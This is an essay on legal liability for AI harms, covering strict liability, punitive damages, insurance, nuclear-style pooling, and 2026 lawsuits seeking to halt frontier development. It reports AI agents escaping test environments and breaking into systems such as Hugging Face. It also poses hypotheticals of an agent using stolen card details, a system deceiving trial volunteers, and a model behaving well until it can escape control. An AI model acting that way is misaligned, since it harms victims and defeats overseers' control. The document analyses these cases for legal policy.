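Paying compensation may not be enough to deter a rich company, so some scholars would also change the criminal law. *The AI Criminal Mastermind* (Krook, 2026) considers agents that hire people through online labour platforms. Suppose a user asks an agent to obtain a cheap laptop, and the agent buys one with stolen card details and pays a courier to collect it. Under the *innocent agent* principle, a person who uses an unwitting courier to commit a crime is guilty of it. Here, an AI system used the courier, and neither the user nor the courier knew about the crime.

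Krook proposes strict liability offences for developers whose systems cause public harm or systemic risks, so prosecutors would not have to prove intent. Users and hired workers would be strictly liable for risks that are common knowledge. Knowingly bypassing an agent's safeguards would be a separate offence that requires intent. Strict liability could also apply to any developer whose agent escaped a test environment and entered someone else's computer.

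American law already has some crimes that do not require intent. In *United States v. Park* (1975), the Supreme Court upheld the conviction of a supermarket chain's president over rodents in a food warehouse, although he had delegated the cleaning. He was fined $250. Courts are more willing to accept such offences when penalties are small, and would be much more reluctant to imprison an engineer who had taken every reasonable precaution.

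A strict liability offence would also mean that any company reporting an escape was admitting to a crime. This would discourage the incident reporting that regulators depend on, unless the law reduced the penalty for companies that reported promptly. Corporate fines with such a reduction seem defensible when a model escapes from a test, because the developer alone chose the model, the safeguards and the network connection. The case for fines is weaker when customers have connected a released model to systems the developer has never seen.

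Cullen O'Keefe, Ketan Ramakrishnan and colleagues argued in 2025 for preventing illegal acts with "law-following AI", agents that refuse to break important laws even when their users tell them to. They would give the agents legal duties but no rights. Those duties would set a standard for the agents' behaviour even though an agent can't be guilty of a crime.

This would help in the case of the bookkeeping assistant, because breaking into an account is plainly illegal. It would help less where lawyers disagree about what the law allows, as they do about some automated copying from websites. It might not have prevented the July intrusions, because a developer has to switch off a model's refusals to measure its hacking ability.

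### AI systems as legal persons

Some scholars would let an AI system own assets and answer for its actions in court. Companies are already legal persons that can own property, make contracts and be sued. In 2017 the European Parliament asked the Commission to consider a status of "electronic persons" for the most sophisticated robots, so that they could pay for damage they caused, but the Commission never proposed one.

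If an AI agent had its own money and compulsory insurance, victims could sue it without having to work out which company was careless. This would matter most if nobody could find an owner, for instance if an agent kept renting servers with cryptocurrency after its creator had disappeared. Peter Salib, a law professor, and Simon Goldstein, a philosopher, add that advanced systems able to own property and make contracts would have more reason to cooperate with people, because they would have something to lose.

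Alexander and colleagues distinguish two kinds of legal person. Legislators create corporate persons for convenience and can abolish them, while human beings have legal rights because of what they are. An AI system would need only the first kind of personhood to pay for harm, so a country could let people sue it without deciding whether it deserves rights. Alexander and colleagues think the law may cope with today's liability cases by treating AI systems as objects, but they expect this to become harder as the systems grow more autonomous and humanlike.

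The main danger of legal personhood for AI agents is that it would protect the companies that make them from liability. Suppose a developer sets up an agent as a separate legal person with $100,000, and the agent causes $5 million of harm. If the victim can sue only the agent, the victim recovers 2% of the loss while the developer keeps its profits. Legislators could prevent this by keeping the developer liable as well, but then the victim would usually sue the developer and gain little from the agent's legal status. Personhood therefore offers victims a clear benefit mainly when an agent has no identifiable owner, and compulsory insurance for developers could cover many of those cases without personhood.

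Several American states have rejected legal personhood for AI. Idaho passed a law in 2022 that denies personhood to AI, animals and inanimate objects, North Dakota followed in 2023, and in 2024 Utah barred its government bodies from granting or recognising it for AI. These laws may not stop an AI system from controlling a company. Shawn Bayern, a law professor, has argued that under some American statutes a person could set up a limited liability company, bind it to follow a program's decisions and then withdraw. The company would be the legal person, not the program, so the bans might not apply.

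## Losses too large for a developer to pay

The judgment-proof problem, in which a company owes more than it could ever pay, is most severe for catastrophes. Suppose a model has a 1 in 10,000 chance each year of causing a catastrophe that costs $1 trillion, and its developer could pay at most $50 billion before going bankrupt. The expected loss to society and the developer's expected liability are:

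1/10,000 × $1 trillion = $100 million a year

1/10,000 × $50 billion = $5 million a year

The other $95 million falls on the victims, or on taxpayers if the state helps them. A safeguard that cost $20 million a year and halved the risk would cut society's expected losses by $50 million, but the developer's expected damages by only $2.5 million.

A leading developer might be unable to pay even $50 billion. Its shares can be worth far more than that, but their price mostly reflects expected future profits, which would shrink after a catastrophe. Lenders and suppliers would also compete with the victims for whatever was left.

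Nobody can sue after a catastrophe that destroys the courts or kills the claimants, so a developer's expected liability for human extinction is zero, however rich the developer is. The law can address that risk only beforehand, for example through licensing.

### Strict liability for abnormally dangerous activities

American courts already impose strict liability for a few activities they class as *abnormally dangerous*, such as blasting with explosives. The doctrine grew out of *Rylands v. Fletcher* (1868), an English case in which water from a mill owner's new reservoir flooded a neighbour's mine. The mill owner had to pay even though he had not been careless himself.

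Under the American Law Institute's current test, an activity is abnormally dangerous if:

- it creates a foreseeable and highly significant risk of physical harm even when everyone involved takes reasonable care;
- and it is not a matter of common usage.

A judge decides this, not a jury. Many courts still use an older six-factor test, under which they also consider whether the activity suits its location and whether its value to the community outweighs the danger.

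Gabriel Weil, who wants liability to lead over regulation, argues that training and deploying frontier models can meet the first condition, because developers don't yet know how to make a model's goals reliably safe. Even an unlikely harm can be a significant risk if it would be enormous. But the condition assumes that everyone takes care, including users. The doctrine therefore fits a model that escapes its developer's control during a test much better than it fits misuse, which it fits badly because an attack on a hospital, for example, requires a criminal user.

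It is harder to predict whether a court would find the second condition met. Only a handful of companies train frontier models, which suggests that the activity is uncommon. But the institute's commentary treats electricity transmission as common usage because power lines are everywhere, even though few companies run them. Developers could argue that chatbots are everywhere too. A claimant might do better to define the activity narrowly, as testing powerful models with their safeguards removed.

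Developers would also cite *Indiana Harbor Belt Railroad v. American Cyanamid* (1990), in which a toxic chemical leaked from a railway tank car near Chicago. A federal appeals court refused to apply strict liability because careful maintenance could have prevented the leak, so negligence law was enough. The same reasoning applies if ordinary testing would have caught a model's fault. Judges have mainly applied the doctrine to physical activities such as blasting and storing explosives, and might not extend it to software.

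In *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses*, Trout (2024) supports strict liability on the ground that developers can usually prevent harm more cheaply than anyone else. Ramakrishnan objects that developers would pay for all the harm without collecting all the benefit. Suppose a model would bring society $10 billion in benefits and $2 billion in expected harm, and would earn its developer $1 billion. Releasing the model would leave society $8 billion better off, but a developer that had to pay for all the harm would expect to lose $1 billion and would cancel the release. It is uncertain how often this would happen, because nobody has good figures for the share of the benefits that developers keep.

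Dickinson's objection to new statutes would count against a strict liability act, but hardly against judges applying a doctrine from 1868.

Strict liability can also lead a judgment-proof company to take less care than negligence would. Suppose the safeguard that halves the risk costs $4 million instead of $20 million. Under strict liability, it reduces the developer's expected liability by only $2.5 million, so the developer skips it. Under negligence, the developer's expected liability is $5 million without the safeguard and zero with it, so the safeguard is worth buying as long as courts would recognise it as reasonable care. Strict liability therefore does little to prevent catastrophes unless the law also makes the developer pay more than it owns, or pay sooner.

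### Weil's punitive damages

In *Tort Law as a Tool for Mitigating Catastrophic Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2024), Weil proposes making the developer pay sooner, by awarding *punitive damages* when a model causes a smaller accident that points to a much larger risk. Courts normally award these damages, a sum on top of compensation, to punish outrageous conduct. Weil would award them without proof of malice or recklessness.

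In one of Weil's examples, an AI system running a clinical trial can't recruit enough volunteers honestly, so it deceives or coerces people into taking part, and some fall ill. The developer can afford to compensate them, but a more powerful system with the same tendencies might have done damage no company could pay for. Punitive damages would charge the developer for having taken that risk.

In the trillion-dollar example, the part of the expected loss that the developer can't pay is $95 million a year. If a related accident has a 1% chance of happening each year, the punitive damages for each one must be:

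$95 million ÷ 1% = $9.5 billion

The developer's expected payments then rise from $5 million to the full $100 million a year, and the $20 million safeguard becomes worth buying if it halves the risk of both kinds of accident. Weil would concentrate the awards on accidents whose prevention would also make a catastrophe less likely, because otherwise a developer could fix the minor fault and leave the greater danger in place.

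A developer can afford the punitive damages when related accidents are common. The July 2026 intrusions, in which models got out of their test environments and did limited damage, are arguably accidents of this kind. If a developer could expect four of them a year, it would owe about $24 million in punitive damages for each.

Rare accidents require awards that the developer can't pay. If an accident has a 0.1% chance of happening each year, the award would be $95 billion, nearly twice the developer's assets. The method works fully in this example only if related accidents are at least 19 times as likely as the catastrophe, because the unpayable $950 billion is 19 times the developer's $50 billion. Some catastrophes might happen without a smaller accident first. If a model behaved well until it was capable enough to escape control, courts would have no earlier accident to punish the developer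 for.

The award also depends on a probability that nobody can measure. Each award would be $95 billion if the jury put the yearly chance of catastrophe at 1 in 1,000, but $950 million if it put the chance at 1 in 100,000. Expert estimates of catastrophic risk from AI vary at least that widely.

The Constitution may be a bigger obstacle. In *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003), the Supreme Court said few punitive awards of ten or more times the compensation would satisfy due process. If a related accident caused $100 million of harm, the award Weil proposes would be 95 times that. In *Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007), the court added that a jury may not punish a defendant directly for harm to people outside the case, and Weil's award would be for harm that had not happened to anyone. The best precedent for Weil is *TXO v. Alliance* (1993), which upheld punitive damages of 526 times the compensation,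 partly because the defendant's scheme could have cost its victim far more than it did, but TXO had acted in bad faith, which Weil would not require.

State law also limits punitive damages. California allows them only on clear and convincing evidence of malice, oppression or fraud, so its legislature would have to change the rule before courts could award them without such evidence. California also forbids insurers to pay punitive damages. The developer must therefore pay them itself, but insurers have no stake in preventing the accidents that lead to them.

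A legislature could avoid some of these problems by setting a fixed civil penalty for each type of near-catastrophe and putting the money into a compensation fund. Under Weil's proposal, the victims of the smaller accident would normally receive the award, or the state would take a share, and the victims of a later catastrophe would get none of it.

### Insurance without a loss record

Compulsory insurance would make a developer pay before any accident. The law could require the developer to carry, say, $10 billion of cover before releasing a frontier model. The insurer would charge an annual premium, and could charge less for a safer model or refuse to cover one that was too risky. Trout adds that competition may favour the developers that most underestimate the danger. With compulsory insurance, their premiums would depend on the insurer's estimate of the risk rather than their own.

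Insuring against such losses is difficult because the premium is hard to set. Car insurers work from records of millions of accidents, but EconoFact notes that insurers lack reliable data for predicting large losses from AI. If one expert puts the yearly chance of a $10 billion loss at 1 in 1,000 and another puts it at 1 in 100,000, the expected cost of covering it is either $10 million or $100,000 a year. An insurer would need very good evidence before basing its premium on the lower figure.

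Insurers also depend on accidents happening separately. An insurer with 10,000 policies of $1 million each can normally expect a few claims a year. If all 10,000 customers use the same model, one fault could produce $10 billion of claims in a day.

Many insurers have responded by reducing their exposure. In 2025 W. R. Berkley, a large American insurer, drafted an "absolute" exclusion of AI claims for several kinds of business policy. In January 2026 Verisk, which writes standard wording for much of the American industry, introduced optional clauses that exclude harm caused by generative AI from general liability policies. These exclusions affect deployers as well as developers. If the wholesaler in the bookkeeping example had such a policy, the supplier would have one fewer source of money.

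Other insurers sell new policies for AI. Since 2018, Munich Re has insured companies against AI that performs worse than promised, and in 2025 the start-up Armilla began offering cover for chatbot errors through underwriters at Lloyd's of London. Tran (2026), in *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law*, explains that the market starts with such risks because it is fairly easy to identify who lost money from a chatbot's mistake, and how much. Neither is easy to identify after a catastrophe spread across many countries and industries.

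The leading developers have little insurance relative to their size. The Decoder's *OpenAI and Anthropic could use investor funds*, citing the Financial Times, put OpenAI's insurance for emerging AI risks at about $300 million, although Semafor noted that the figure was disputed. That amount would cover 0.03% of a trillion-dollar loss. OpenAI was considering *self-insurance*, setting aside some of its investors' money for claims. This helps a company survive a lawsuit, but it doesn't increase what victims can collect, because the money was already part of the company's assets.

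Semafor compares AI insurance to cyber insurance in the 2010s, when insurers without historical data suffered massive losses, then raised premiums, narrowed their policies and built better models of the risk. The comparison is encouraging for ordinary AI losses but less so for extreme ones, because Lloyd's has required its cyber insurers since 2023 to exclude the most serious state-backed attacks.

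### Anthropic's disclosure

In the prospectus for its stock market listing, filed publicly on 26 October 2026, Anthropic told investors that its insurance "may not provide sufficient coverage" for AI-related incidents (quoted in Zeballos-Roig, 2026, *Anthropic warns its insurance may not cover a 'catastrophic AI-related incident'*). One insurer, or even the whole industry, might lack the capacity or expertise to cover the harm from a catastrophe, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic IPO Filing Warns Catastrophic AI Losses Could Exceed Insurance Capacity* (2026).

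*Anthropic’s IPO filing admits a worst-case AI disaster could be too big* (Sellers, 2026) reports that the company's insurance has already failed to cover one loss in full, a $1.5 billion copyright settlement. Anthropic also disclosed *uncapped indemnities*, which are promises to cover other parties' losses without limit. After a serious accident, those parties could compete with the victims for Anthropic's assets.

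Companies list remote dangers in a prospectus because investors can sue over risks that they left out, so these warnings are weak evidence of how likely a catastrophe is. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) quotes Anthropic's statements that its safeguards "are incomplete" and that its best models could meaningfully help people trying to develop chemical or biological weapons. These statements would still make it very hard for Anthropic to argue in court that harm of that kind was unforeseeable.

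The disclosure also matters for legislators, because requiring more cover than insurers were willing to sell would amount to a ban on frontier models.

### How the United States insures nuclear power

Congress faced a similar problem in the 1950s, when private insurers would cover only a small part of the damage that a reactor accident might cause. It responded with the Price–Anderson Act of 1957. For large commercial reactors, the system now works as follows:

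1. The operator buys $500 million of liability insurance for each site. The seller is American Nuclear Insurers, a pool of insurance companies.
2. If an accident costs more, every operator in the country contributes up to about $158 million for each of its reactors, plus a possible 5% surcharge. An operator pays no more than about $25 million per reactor in any year.
3. Liability ends when this money runs out. If the claims seem likely to exceed it, a federal court approves a plan for dividing it among the victims.
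4. Congress has promised to consider further compensation, which could come from taxpayers or from new charges on the industry. It has not guaranteed any amount.

With about 95 reactors in the scheme, the cap is:

$500 million + (95 × $158 million × 1.05) ≈ $16.3 billion

In a serious enough accident, operators give up most of their defences, so victims do not have to prove that the operator was careless. The insurance also covers the companies that designed and supplied the reactor, so victims can draw on the same fund whoever was at fault. In 2024 Congress extended the scheme to 2065.

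The scheme worked well after the partial meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, a modest accident for which insurers paid about $71 million in claims and legal costs. Operators have never had to make the pooled payments, so nobody knows how smoothly that part would work.

### Copying the nuclear regime for AI

*Catastrophic Liability* calls nuclear energy the most direct parallel to frontier AI, but accepts that the sources and likelihood of an AI catastrophe are less clear. Under Trout's more detailed plan, developers would be strictly liable for "critical AI occurrences", meaning events that caused catastrophic losses or easily could have. They alone would be liable, up to a cap, and would have to carry insurance. Making one party responsible reduces litigation and lets insurers devote all their capacity to that party. But it would also protect a careless deployer from claims, even though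 the deployer may be the only one that can see how the model is being used.

Trout expects the insurers to act partly as regulators. Competing insurers have little reason to pay for safety research, since their rivals would benefit too. In a market this risky they would probably have to form a single pool, as nuclear insurers did, and the pool would keep the benefit of preventing accidents. American Nuclear Insurers sends engineers to inspect plants. The nuclear operators also inspect each other through an industry body, the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations. Trout writes that when one utility ignored warnings, the institute took them to the utility's board and the federal regulator, which led to two top executives being fired.

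AI insurers could not copy those inspections directly, because nobody can yet measure a model's safety as engineers measure a reactor's. They could still check simpler things, such as whether test environments are closed and whether anyone reads the alerts.

Pooled payments would also be harder to arrange, because there are so few frontier developers. If five companies had to raise the $15.8 billion that nuclear operators would contribute, each would owe about $3.2 billion, and if they had to raise $200 billion, each would owe $40 billion. A catastrophe caused by one company's model might also drive customers away from all five, just when they had to pay. But pooling would give each company a strong reason to monitor the other four.

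### Whether a cap is a subsidy

Critics call the nuclear cap a subsidy because operators don't pay for the risk above it. Japan's government estimated the total cost of the 2011 Fukushima disaster at more than ¥20 trillion, or well over $100 billion, which is several times the American cap. The subsidy's value is hard to estimate. The Congressional Budget Office put it at about $600,000 per reactor per year in 2008, while the economists Jeffrey Dubin and Geoffrey Rothwell estimated more than $20 million in 1990.

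Tran questions whether governments should use public money to support private AI risks at all. Vaccines and clean energy clearly benefit the public, which helps justify state support for their makers, but the case for AI is less obvious.

Trout replies that bankruptcy already caps liability. A legal cap set well above what a developer owns, together with mandatory insurance, would make the developer pay more than it does now. The table applies this to the trillion-dollar example, on the assumption that premiums equal expected claims.

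| Rule | Developer's expected payment per year | Share of the $100 million expected loss |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary liability, with $50 billion of assets | $5 million | 5% |
| Cap of $16.3 billion, as for nuclear power | $1.6 million | 1.6% |
| Cap of $200 billion, fully insured | $20 million | 20% |
| Weil's punitive damages, if every award is paid | $100 million | 100% |
| Complete shield from liability | $0 | 0% |

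Both sides are partly right. A $200 billion cap would quadruple what the developer pays, but others would still bear 80% of the expected loss. A cap as low as the nuclear one would be worse for victims than no cap, because the developer could pay more than that. Trout mentions $200 billion as a level beyond which raising the cap would probably reduce AI development rather than make it more careful.

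Private insurers are unlikely to sell one company $200 billion of cover, so the government would have to provide most of it. *Insuring Uninsurable Risks from AI* (2024), a companion paper by Trout, proposes that developers pay the government a yearly fee based on a survey of experts, who would be rewarded for honest answers. Unlike a lawsuit, the fee could reflect even the risk of extinction. It would in effect be a tax on estimated danger, and the estimates would be as disputed as those in Weil's formula, but the government could collect it without waiting for an accident.

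### Bills on liability for extreme harm

A 2026 Illinois bill, SB 3444, would have shielded frontier developers from liability for "critical harms", such as the death or serious injury of at least 100 people or $1 billion of property damage. The shield would have covered only developers that published safety and transparency reports and did not cause the harm intentionally or recklessly. OpenAI supported the bill and Anthropic opposed it. Illinois instead enacted SB 315, which requires annual audits.

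Under the shield, a careless developer could have owed damages for an accident that injured 99 people but nothing for one that injured 100. A supporter could argue that the shield costs victims little, since the developer would go bankrupt anyway, and that it rewards openness. But $50 billion is a lot of money to victims even if their losses are larger, and California and New York already require such reports without offering immunity.

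Rhode Island's S 358, introduced in 2025, took the opposite approach. It would have made developers strictly liable to people who were not using the model when the model did something that would be a tort if a person did it, and the user neither intended nor could have foreseen it. The supplier in the bookkeeping example would probably have had a good claim. A committee held the bill for further study, and it has not become law.

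The Rhode Island bill would make it easier to win a case against a developer, but it would not require the developer to carry insurance, so the developer would be no more able to pay. In the trillion-dollar example, the developer's expected liability would therefore still be at most $5 million a year.

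## Lawsuits that ask courts to halt development

Courts can grant an injunction before harm occurs, whereas damages are no use after a catastrophe that leaves nobody able to pay them or nobody able to sue. In autumn 2026, nine states and four nonprofit groups asked American courts to restrict the development of more capable models, while other claimants sued four developers for allegedly agreeing to slow down. Reportedly, no court had ordered a halt to development by early December.

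### What a claimant must prove

Courts can grant a permanent injunction after a trial. A temporary injunction lasts only until the trial, so the judge must decide on it before hearing all the evidence. Under the federal test from *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a claimant must show that it will probably win and that it will probably, not just possibly, suffer irreparable harm without the order. The balance of hardship and the public interest must also favour the order. California's judges consider the chance of winning together with the harm to each side, so a strong showing on one can make up for a weak showing on the other.

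In 1986 the federal appeals judge Richard Posner put this kind of weighing into a formula. A judge should grant a temporary injunction if

*P* × *H* > (1 − *P*) × *D*

Here *P* is the probability that the claimant will win at trial, *H* is the harm from wrongly refusing the order and *D* is the harm from wrongly granting it. Suppose the claimants have a 10% chance of winning, and a year's freeze would cost developers and their customers $50 billion. The expected harm without the order must then exceed

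(0.9 ÷ 0.1) × $50 billion = $450 billion

If a catastrophe would cost $10 trillion, its probability during that year would have to be above 4.5%. Few judges do this arithmetic, and one who followed *Winter* strictly might refuse an injunction even then, because a harm with a 4.5% chance of happening isn't probable.

Claimants also need *standing*, a personal stake in the case. In 2010 a federal appeals court rejected a suit over the Large Hadron Collider, a particle accelerator near Geneva that the claimants feared might destroy the Earth. The court held that a speculative fear of future harm did not give them standing. One large difference AI claimants can point to is that the collider's physicists said it was safe.

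### The nonprofits' complaint

On 12 November 2026 the Irreplaceable Education Fund, Public Citizen, Heat Initiative and the Alliance for Secure AI sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX's AI division in San Francisco. They rely on California's Unfair Competition Law, which bans unfair business practices and practices that break other laws. The violation they allege is a *public nuisance*, an unreasonable interference with a community's health, safety or use of property. ABC News' *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (2026) reports their claim that the companies endanger public health and interfere with property such as computer systems.

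The lawsuits challenge practices that include developing systems the companies cannot reliably control, pursuing AGI, and moving towards *recursive self-improvement*, in which AI systems build more capable successors with little human involvement. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* cites the July intrusions and smaller incidents, such as an attempt to hack the University of New Mexico's digital library. These are allegations, though the companies have admitted some of the incidents.

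The groups base much of their argument on statements by the companies' own leaders. They quote Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world" and Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that AI's future goes "really, really badly". They also cite Elon Musk's comparison of AI development to "summoning the demon" and a Google DeepMind paper on AGI that discusses harms severe enough to "permanently destroy humanity".

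A company can't easily keep its chief executive's statements out of evidence. Such statements prove what executives feared, but they don't prove how likely any one model is to cause a disaster. Amodei's figure, for example, covers the future of AI as a whole, including what other companies and governments do with it.

In *Four nonprofits are suing OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, and SpaceX*, Hetzscholdt (2026) reports that the groups want the court to bar each company from developing or deploying systems more capable than its best on 12 November 2026. They also want the order to bar AI systems from autonomously conducting or directing research into more capable AI. If each company's limit were its own best model, a company that was behind its competitors on that date could not legally catch up.

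Suing in state court helps the groups establish standing. Since 2004, a private claimant under California's Unfair Competition Law must have lost money or property. The groups say they had to divert resources from other work to address the threat from AI. The US Supreme Court rejected a similar argument in a 2024 case about abortion pills, but California's Supreme Court ruled in 2023 that diverted staff time can be enough, provided the group didn't spend it on the lawsuit.

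Meta declined to comment, and the other companies did not immediately respond, according to Claims Journal's *OpenAI, Google, Anthropic Hit With Lawsuit Seeking Halt to Frontier AI Development* (2026).

### Florida and eight other states

Florida had already asked for something similar when its attorney general, James Uthmeier, sued OpenAI and Altman personally on 1 June. The ten counts include deceptive practices, negligence and public nuisance, and the state is seeking up to $10,000 per violation, according to PPC Land's *Florida sues OpenAI and Sam Altman over ChatGPT public safety risks* (2026).

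On 28 September Uthmeier asked the Highlands County court for a temporary injunction that would stop OpenAI from developing new models without independent guardrails and keep minors in Florida off ChatGPT. Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*, reports that Florida also wants to stop the chatbot from using first-person language and from prolonging conversations. In the motion, Florida calls OpenAI "the greatest public nuisance ever created by the hand of man" (quoted in Slashdot, *Florida Invokes Extinction Fears In Legal Bid To Halt OpenAI Development*, 2026).

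Florida's lawyers argued that OpenAI had publicly endorsed such an order and had "asked the government to tie them to the mast". The lawyers cited Paul Christiano, who warned of a "meaningful risk" of irreversible loss of control when he joined the company's board that month.

*Florida asks for order to halt ChatGPT development* (Walker and Lotz, 2026) reports that OpenAI had recently announced it was pausing training of its most capable models until it had better safeguards. A pause weakens the case for an urgent order but doesn't normally end a lawsuit, because the company could resume training once the case was dismissed. OpenAI said it would work with Florida on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company". The motion was still pending in mid-November.

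Eight more states sued OpenAI on 14 October. Bernard and Hendrix explain that the states filed in separate courts but share lawyers, that their complaints contain long identical passages, and that Iowa added a count about testing autonomous agents.

| Claimants | Court | Limit sought on development |
|---|---|---|
| Florida | Highlands County, Florida | No new OpenAI models without independent guardrails |
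| Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia | One state court in each | No self-improving OpenAI models unless the company can ensure they are aligned with human values |
| Four nonprofits | San Francisco | No models above the November 2026 level at five companies, and no AI-directed AI research |

The eight states' condition may amount to a ban, since METR could not confidently rule out misalignment in Anthropic's models. An order from one court could also be enough to halt development, because a developer trains one model for the whole country. If eight judges refused an order and the ninth granted it, OpenAI would have to obey the ninth.

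### What earlier nuisance suits achieved

States and cities have sued whole industries for public nuisance, and have mostly obtained money. In 1998 tobacco companies agreed to pay 46 states at least $206 billion over 25 years and to limit their advertising, but they kept selling cigarettes. Nuisance was only one of the states' claims, and a federal judge in Texas had dismissed that claim.

Opioid makers, distributors and pharmacies have agreed to pay more than $50 billion to settle lawsuits, but plaintiffs did worse when courts ruled on the law. Oklahoma's Supreme Court overturned a $465 million judgment against Johnson & Johnson in 2021, holding that nuisance law did not cover the sale of a lawful product. Ohio's Supreme Court ruled in 2024 that a state statute barred such nuisance claims.

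The closest match to the AI suits is a climate case, because the claimants also wanted a court to limit an industry's activity. In *American Electric Power v. Connecticut* (2011), several states asked the courts to cap power companies' carbon emissions and lower the cap every year. The Supreme Court unanimously refused because Congress had given the question to the Environmental Protection Agency, which the court said was better equipped than judges to answer it. Later climate suits have relied on state law and mostly sought money.

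Florida also has to deal with a 2001 ruling in which one of its own appeals courts rejected Miami-Dade County's attempt to make gun manufacturers redesign their products. The court held that judges cannot use injunctions to enact regulations. Florida can answer that a gun maker doesn't control the person who fires the gun, whereas OpenAI was running the agents that broke into Hugging Face.

### Why a judge might refuse

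Law360's *Sue To Stop AI Armageddon?* reported lawyers' doubts about suits to prevent an AI catastrophe. The most obvious difficulty is that no such catastrophe has happened. Florida says in its motion that only "the grace of the Almighty" has kept an OpenAI agent from shutting down a power grid, thereby conceding that none has done so. The claimants' best reply is that smaller intrusions have happened repeatedly. That would support an order against more intrusions, but a freeze on all stronger models would need much more justification.

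The companies will also argue that legislatures should decide whether to halt development. California judges can decline an Unfair Competition Law case that would require them to settle complex economic policy, and the state's legislature chose disclosure over a ban when it passed SB 53. The nonprofits could reply that nuisance law excuses only what a statute expressly authorises, and SB 53 doesn't authorise anyone to endanger the public. That reply defeats the argument that SB 53 protects the companies, but not the argument that one trial judge shouldn't set policy for five of the world's largest AI developers.

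Courts have halted new technology when a statute set a requirement they could enforce. In 1984 a federal judge stopped the first authorised outdoor release of genetically engineered bacteria, and an appeals court largely agreed. The judge had to decide only whether federal officials had properly assessed the environmental risks, as the law required, not whether the bacteria were dangerous. No American statute requires a comparable assessment before a developer trains an AI model.

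Free speech is a less certain defence. Developers could argue that a ban on building a model is a *prior restraint*, an order that stops speech before it happens, which courts almost never allow. But training a model is also conduct, like building a machine. In 1979 a federal judge did bar a magazine from printing an article on how hydrogen bombs work, because of the possible consequences. The government abandoned the case once similar material appeared elsewhere. An order against five companies would likewise lose its purpose if others published equally capable models.

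Preemption is a weak defence for now. The power companies won in 2011 because Congress had put an agency in charge of emissions, but Congress has given no agency that role for frontier models. Even the FRONTIER Act would leave nuisance law in place, though a court might find that a state-ordered freeze conflicted with the Act.

A judge willing to halt development would still have to write an order that engineers could follow. "More capable" could refer to test scores, the length of tasks a model completes or its skill at hacking, and a new model can be better at one and worse at another. Developers already use AI in their own research, so someone would have to decide when it is directing that research rather than assisting with it. Judges can appoint experts and monitors for such work. One federal judge supervised the break-up of the telephone company AT&T for more than a decade, but he was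 enforcing terms that the company and the government had negotiated.

A court is much more likely to grant a narrower order than one that halts development. If a court forbade OpenAI to test hacking agents on any network connected to the internet, the order would address a harm that had already happened once, and technicians could check compliance without measuring the agents' capabilities.

### The suit against slowing down

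Developers also face an antitrust lawsuit over an alleged agreement to slow development. On 12 September 2026, Amodei published an essay urging the industry to slow down jointly. Altman, Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis publicly agreed the same day. Six days later, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued the four companies behind them in federal court in California, on behalf of a proposed nationwide class of subscribers. They allege an illegal agreement that would make their subscriptions worth less, according to Huamani (2026), in *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement*. The title of Law360's report, *AI Cos. Hit With Antitrust Suit Over Deal To 'Pace The Frontier'*, quotes the phrase at the centre of the case.

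The main US antitrust statute, the Sherman Act of 1890, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. A company may slow down alone, and the subscribers don't object to that. They object to rivals agreeing to do it. Successful claimants recover three times their loss. If a slowdown cost 10 million subscribers $2 a month each for a year, the damages would be

3 × 10 million × $2 × 12 = $720 million

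The subscribers must first prove that the companies made an agreement. Four executives can publicly support the same idea without promising each other anything, and companies may lawfully copy a rival's public conduct. The subscribers must also show that development has slowed, or soon will, because of the agreement.

If plaintiffs prove an agreement among developers, good intentions may not make it lawful. In *National Society of Professional Engineers v. United States* (1978), engineers defended a ban on competitive bidding by arguing that price competition would lead to unsafe buildings. The Supreme Court held that competitors may not justify a restraint by claiming that competition itself is dangerous. Developers would need to describe their agreement as a safety standard that makes products better, which is plausible for a shared test for dangerous capabilities but much harder for a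 promise to release weaker models.

### How joint restraint could become lawful

Amodei anticipated the problem and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". Altman answered that OpenAI did not need to wait for one. AI companies later approached Congress and regulators about a broad exemption, which the Trump administration dismissed as "moat-digging", according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*. Senator Josh Hawley said there was "no world" in which he would agree to one. Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, call the request a ruse and propose structured safety talks instead.

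The suspicion is reasonable because companies that agree to train smaller models also save billions of dollars on computing, and a leader that persuades its rivals to pause keeps its lead. But a waiver for sharing incident reports or test methods would carry little of that risk, because it would not let companies limit what their competitors build.

Some protection already exists. The lawyer Miller, in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, argues that developers have more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Several existing rules could help:

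- Companies may lobby together for a law that slows them all down, and the subscribers accept this.
- The Justice Department can review a proposed agreement and state that it doesn't intend to sue, but private claimants still can.
- Under the Defense Production Act, the president can approve voluntary agreements among companies for national defence. Participants gain an antitrust defence, while officials supervise the agreement.
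- A state can displace competition with regulation if its policy is clear and its officials actively supervise the companies. A board that the developers ran themselves would not qualify.

None of these fits a general slowdown perfectly. The Defense Production Act comes closest, because it combines legal protection with government supervision, but its use depends on a president who wants American developers to move faster than China's.

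Companies would not need an antitrust exemption if a statute limited capability directly, because each would be obeying the law instead of making a deal with its rivals. Likewise, if a Florida judge ordered OpenAI to stop training stronger models, it could comply without any risk under the Sherman Act. Uthmeier invited Altman to join the request for an injunction, but a settlement would bind only OpenAI. If the other developers negotiated matching terms with each other, the subscribers could challenge that agreement too.

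## Harm and enforcement across borders

An injunction or an award of damages has little effect if the developer and its money are in a country that will not enforce it. Suppose a Californian developer trains a model and runs it on servers in Ireland. A Brazilian company uses the model as an agent to manage pumps at foreign waterworks. The agent wrongly raises the chlorine dose at a plant in Germany, and 300 people fall ill. At €20,000 each, their claims come to €6 million.

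### From a German court to Californian assets

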